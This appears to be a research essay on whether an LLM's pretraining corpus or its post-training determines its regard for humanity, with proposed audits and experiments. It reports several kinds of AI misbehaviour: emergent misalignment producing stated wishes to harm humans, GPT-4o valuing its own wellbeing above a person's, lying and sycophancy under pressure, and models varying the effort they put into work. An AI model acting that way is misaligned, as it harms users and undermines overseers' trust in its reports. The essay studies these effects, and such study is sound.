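The strongest version of the balance account assumes only that a model has a default attitude toward humanity, not that it holds a single opinion. Developers can't post-train a model on every situation, whereas pretraining covers nearly everything people write about. Where post-training gives no guidance, the model does what writers usually do, so if most writers speak well of humankind, the model will too. The political audit has weaknesses, but the correlation of 0.88 it found between models and their training data fits this account.

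The order in which a model learns character traits may fit it too. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, copies its developers saved during pretraining. They searched each one for persona vectors, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes as patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. To find the "evil" vector, they had the model write about a character who means to cause harm and about a harmless one, then took the difference in its average internal activity between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it wrote made the text more malicious.

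The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of pretraining, while the humor vector still barely worked at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that simple traits that are common online appear earlier. They didn't count how common each trait was, but an audit could. Even if the most common traits did appear first, in exact order, that would show only that a model learns to portray common traits first.

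### The selection account

The fullest version of the selection account is the persona selection model. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over characters. Each post-training example is then evidence about which character the assistant is, so characters who would probably give the answer in the example become more likely and the others less likely.

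Suppose that 60% of the speakers in a corpus are rude and despise humanity, 20% are rude and like it, 19% are helpful and like it, and 1% are helpful and despise it. Post-training on courteous answers about spreadsheets practically rules out the rude speakers. Both groups of helpful speakers would give the same answers, so the odds between them stay at 19 to one. The assistant then has a 5% chance of despising humanity, although 61% of the speakers do. To predict the assistant's attitude, an auditor would need to know what share of the helpful speakers despise humanity.

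Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to slip security flaws into code began to express a desire to harm humans, a result known as emergent misalignment. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code. The selection account explains the difference well, since only unrequested sabotage is evidence of a malicious character.

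Other evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which mapped the characters a model can play. The study had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity across roles. The roles differed mainly along one scale, with fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant persona was almost at the consultants' end.

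The researchers then pushed two base models toward the assistant's end of this axis. The models more often completed "My job is to" by writing about supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and "I would describe myself as" with words like "friendly" and "kind". Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model has already learned. This agrees with *Story Imprinting*, where helpful characters influenced an assistant more than dismissive ones did.

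An auditor could use the axis to check coders' judgements of which speakers resemble an assistant, but it doesn't measure regard for people. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but a model that had just played a demon gave more harmful answers.

### The later-training account

This account depends on what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting cruel text as much as kind text, and only later training rewards it for how it treats users. Later training could even produce goals that belong to no character in the corpus, and counting the corpus's speakers would not reveal them. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that developers reward for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch to whichever persona holds the user's attention, although none of the personas has the goal of keeping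 users engaged.

One reported preference appeared only after pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem, which the model likes, and planning to poison a city's water, which it dislikes. Although it was completing the user's words rather than replying as the assistant, it wrote the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had evidently created a preference that affected more than the assistant's own lines. However, developers train directly against helping poisoners, so this result is weak evidence about attitudes that post-training doesn't target.

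A strict version of this account, in which the corpus makes no difference, is already hard to defend. Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in pretraining and still found differences after identical post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* after adding a single speaker. They inserted short first-person reflections, which another model wrote to express a chosen set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. This added only about 0.55% to the training text. Models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first in moral dilemmas, while models trained on them only in midtraining, or never, put learning and creativity first.

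The benefits shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the added speaker. Each reflection also followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies, which linked that speaker to the assistant. No ordinary corpus has a marker like this for the kind doctors in it. The experiment shows that one voice can have influence far beyond its share of the text, but it doesn't show that post-training would pick out such a voice without the marker.

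### Why one overall ratio says little

The accounts make different predictions about assistants, but not about base models:

| What the researcher compares | Balance account | Selection account | Later-training account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model's writing and its corpus | They match | They match | They match |
| Assistants with different corpora and the same post-training | Differ with the overall balance | Differ with the balance among assistant-like speakers | Hardly differ |
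| Assistants with the same corpus and different post-training | Hardly differ | Differ if the examples suggest different characters | Differ with what the training rewards |

None of the accounts predicts the ratio of friendly to hostile text, so almost any ratio fits all three. Testing the assistant as well often doesn't help to distinguish them. For example, a friendly corpus and a friendly assistant fit all three, because developers train assistants to be friendly. A hostile corpus and a friendly assistant would count against the balance account, but its defenders could reply that the kindness in ordinary stories outweighs the hostile remarks about humanity.

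How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how much more probable the result is under one account than another. For example, a reader might consider the selection and balance accounts equally likely, and expect an assistant trained on a mostly friendly corpus to be friendly with probability 0.9 under the selection account and 0.8 under the balance account. If the assistant is friendly, the reader's confidence in the selection account should rise from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

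Now suppose the corpus is hostile overall but its helpful speakers are friendly. The reader might expect a friendly assistant with probability 0.7 under the selection account and 0.2 under the balance account. Finding one raises their confidence in the selection account to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. About eleven independent results from friendly corpora would have the same effect. These probabilities are invented, but an auditor should write down real ones before testing the model, because all three accounts are loose enough to explain most results afterwards.

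A single target also gives only one pair of numbers per model, one from its corpus and one from its test. A correlation would need many models with different corpora, and the corpora in the political audit were very similar. Suppose the friendly share typically varies by two percentage points between corpora, while a test of a model is typically off by four. Even if every model's true share matched its corpus exactly, the expected correlation would be only 2 / √(2² + 4²), or about 0.45.

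### Targets, speakers and checkpoints

An auditor can get more pairs of numbers by measuring attitudes toward animals, AIs and institutions as well as humans. Four targets are still too few, because a correlation across four has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold falls to 0.71 for eight targets and 0.58 for twelve, so the auditor could split the broad targets, for example into pets and farm animals, chatbots and fictional robots, or courts and companies. Some preferences, such as for dogs over tax offices, are probably shared by nearly every corpus, so the auditor should also check that a model's attitudes match its own corpus better than they match other corpora.

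Comparing attitudes toward different targets may also show where post-training has changed them. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) disabled the internal mechanism behind refusals in three small assistants, which roughly simulates removing their safety training. They then asked the assistants to rate how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 4.0 to 5.6 for animals and from 2.4 to 4.4 for chatbots. For humans it rose from 7.0 to 7.6, which was not statistically significant. Attributing a mind to something is different from wishing it well, but if goodwill follows a similar pattern, a corpus might predict an assistant's attitude toward humans much better than its attitude toward AIs.

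Breaking the results down by speaker helps distinguish the balance account from the selection account. The most useful corpora are those in which helpful speakers' attitudes toward humanity differ from everyone else's, since the two accounts then predict different assistants. The auditor will probably need extra expert labels, because helpful speakers who despise humanity are presumably rare.

Comparing checkpoints of one open model avoids the differences in design and size that complicate comparisons between models. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers have released both its checkpoints and its corpus. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so the balance of attitudes in it probably changes little from one pretraining checkpoint to the next. The useful comparisons are therefore between checkpoints from before and after the text changes, at the start of midtraining and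 at each stage of post-training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and sycophancy in Olmo 3 weakened only when its developers trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, not in the earlier stage, when it imitated example conversations. Vectors from early pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. The later-training account also predicts this, because a model that can write villains has to represent malice somehow, so the result doesn't show that the assistant inherits malice.

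### Testing a model's regard for humans

Tests of models' attitudes toward animals can be adapted to test their attitudes toward humans. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things for human use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% to be morally wrong.

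In a test about humans, researchers could likewise ask a model whether "the planet would be better off without us" is contemptuous of humanity, and then whether it is wrong. The first question tests whether the model recognizes an attitude, and the second whether it shares it. The test should also include harmless remarks. Every statement in the animal test was speciesist, so a model that always answered "speciesist" would have scored 100%.

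The researchers also used dilemmas in which the model can rescue only one of two sinking boats. The models chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. But they showed no preference between a human and an animal with equal mental capacities, and they tended to save a more capable animal over a less capable human. The researchers tentatively suggest that models care about mental capacity more than species. If so, their preference for humans might disappear when the alternative is an AI more capable than any person. Replacing the animals with such AIs would test this.

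Another approach is to measure how charitably a model describes people's motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the assistant version of Gemma 4 12B a story about an employee who either reports colleagues' misconduct or keeps quiet, then had it complete a sentence about the employee's reasons. At most 1% of its completions mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the story gave the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of the model's completions mentioned a hostile motive. The model could evidently identify malice, but it needed more reason than people do before attributing it to the employee.

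This charity could come from the corpus or from post-training. A related test of motive ratings included the base model as well as the assistant, but the base model's ratings differed by only about half a point on a six-point scale between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite. The assistant's ratings differed by more than two points.

Unfinished text suits base models better than rating scales do. Lu and colleagues used sentence openings, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues turned questions into stories about a man called Alex. To test regard for humans, a researcher could write "After forty years as a nurse, she had come to believe that people" and compare the probabilities the model gives to several prepared endings. The base model and the assistant should receive the same openings, and the assistant should also answer ordinary questions.

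Tests of the model should also vary the speaker. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Gemma-3-27B's preferences among 500 tasks under fifteen personas and with no persona. A similar test could compare how a base model writes nurses, internet trolls and novelists with how the corpus portrays them. Under all three accounts, the two should match, so a large mismatch would suggest a fault in the audit or the test.

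Measuring internal activity may allow a fairer comparison between base models and assistants. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion internally as clearly as post-trained ones do. Wu and Shi found that the internal signal of malicious intent was no stronger in the base version of Gemma than in the assistant. This hints that post-training didn't cause the model's reluctance to suspect malice, but the result comes from one small model, and the measurement may miss some of what the model represents.

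### Why stated attitudes may not predict conduct

An assistant that speaks warmly about humanity may still treat people badly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior in nine sets of tests, including tests of lying under pressure and giving in when a user disputes a correct answer. The correlation between the predictions and what the models did was only 0.04.

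Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. Asking an assistant whether it cares about humanity may therefore mostly reveal its prediction of what an assistant would say. The average behavior of the other models predicted a model's conduct much better, at 0.53. An auditor should therefore check whether a corpus predicts anything about a model that this average doesn't.

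Asking models to rank their values may be no better. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares models' stated rankings of values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. The rank correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, both figures are consistent with no relationship.

Researchers can also infer attitudes from many choices between two outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American. But such trade-offs depend heavily on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives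 in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. The rates without a writing task were not an average of the rates with one, so a test of regard for humans has to cover several contexts.

Even consistent choices may not affect how well a model does a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that if their essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Most outcomes involved saving lives in a particular group. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred, 51.2% of the time, the text written for an outcome the model had ranked highly, which is indistinguishable from chance.

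Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they could vary the quality of their work. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, their text won only 40.5% of comparisons with text written for no stated cause. Consequences for people therefore sometimes affected the work, though this may reflect training against particular harms more than concern for the victims.

Researchers should therefore pair an audit with tests of conduct. They could give an agent a task that it can finish faster by harming strangers, without mentioning the harm in the instructions. Testing models late in long conversations would also help. Lu and colleagues found that discussing a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI tended to pull models away from the assistant persona, which made harmful answers more likely.

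### Possible findings and what to do next

The table pairs possible audit findings with results from a model.

| Finding | What it would support | What it would not show | Follow-up experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly text about humankind outnumbers hostile text four to one, and the assistant is friendly | Very little, because all three accounts expect it | That the text made the assistant friendly | Train small models on different ratios, with the same post-training |
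| The corpus is hostile overall, but its helpful speakers and the assistant are friendly | Selection over balance | That selection is right, since later training could also make the assistant friendly | Give the hostile remarks to helpful speakers and retrain |
| Across twelve targets, the assistant matches its own corpus better than other corpora | An influence of the corpus that survives post-training | That explicit statements are the cause, and not how people in the text treat each target | Change only the explicit statements about one target and retrain |
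| The base model matches the corpus on every target, but the assistant differs on AIs | A strong effect of later training on that target | That the corpus has no effect on regard for humans | Repeat post-training without the examples about AI |
| Midtraining text is more hostile than pretraining text, and the model's regard for humans falls during midtraining | An effect of midtraining | That the hostile text caused the fall, or that the fall outlasts post-training | Repeat midtraining with neutral text on the same subjects |
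| AI characters voice most of the hostility | A reason to test how the model behaves when playing an AI | That the assistant is hostile by default | Give the same lines to human characters and retrain |
| Two corpora differ greatly, even among helpful speakers, but assistants with the same post-training treat people alike | Later training | That the corpora make no difference in unfamiliar situations | Test both assistants in long conversations and after some further training |

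Most of these experiments require training at least two models that differ in one respect, which is affordable only for small models. Small models may not show an effect that larger ones would. In the study by Minder and colleagues, models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining made fewer risky choices than models trained on them only in midtraining. The difference was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, but 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.
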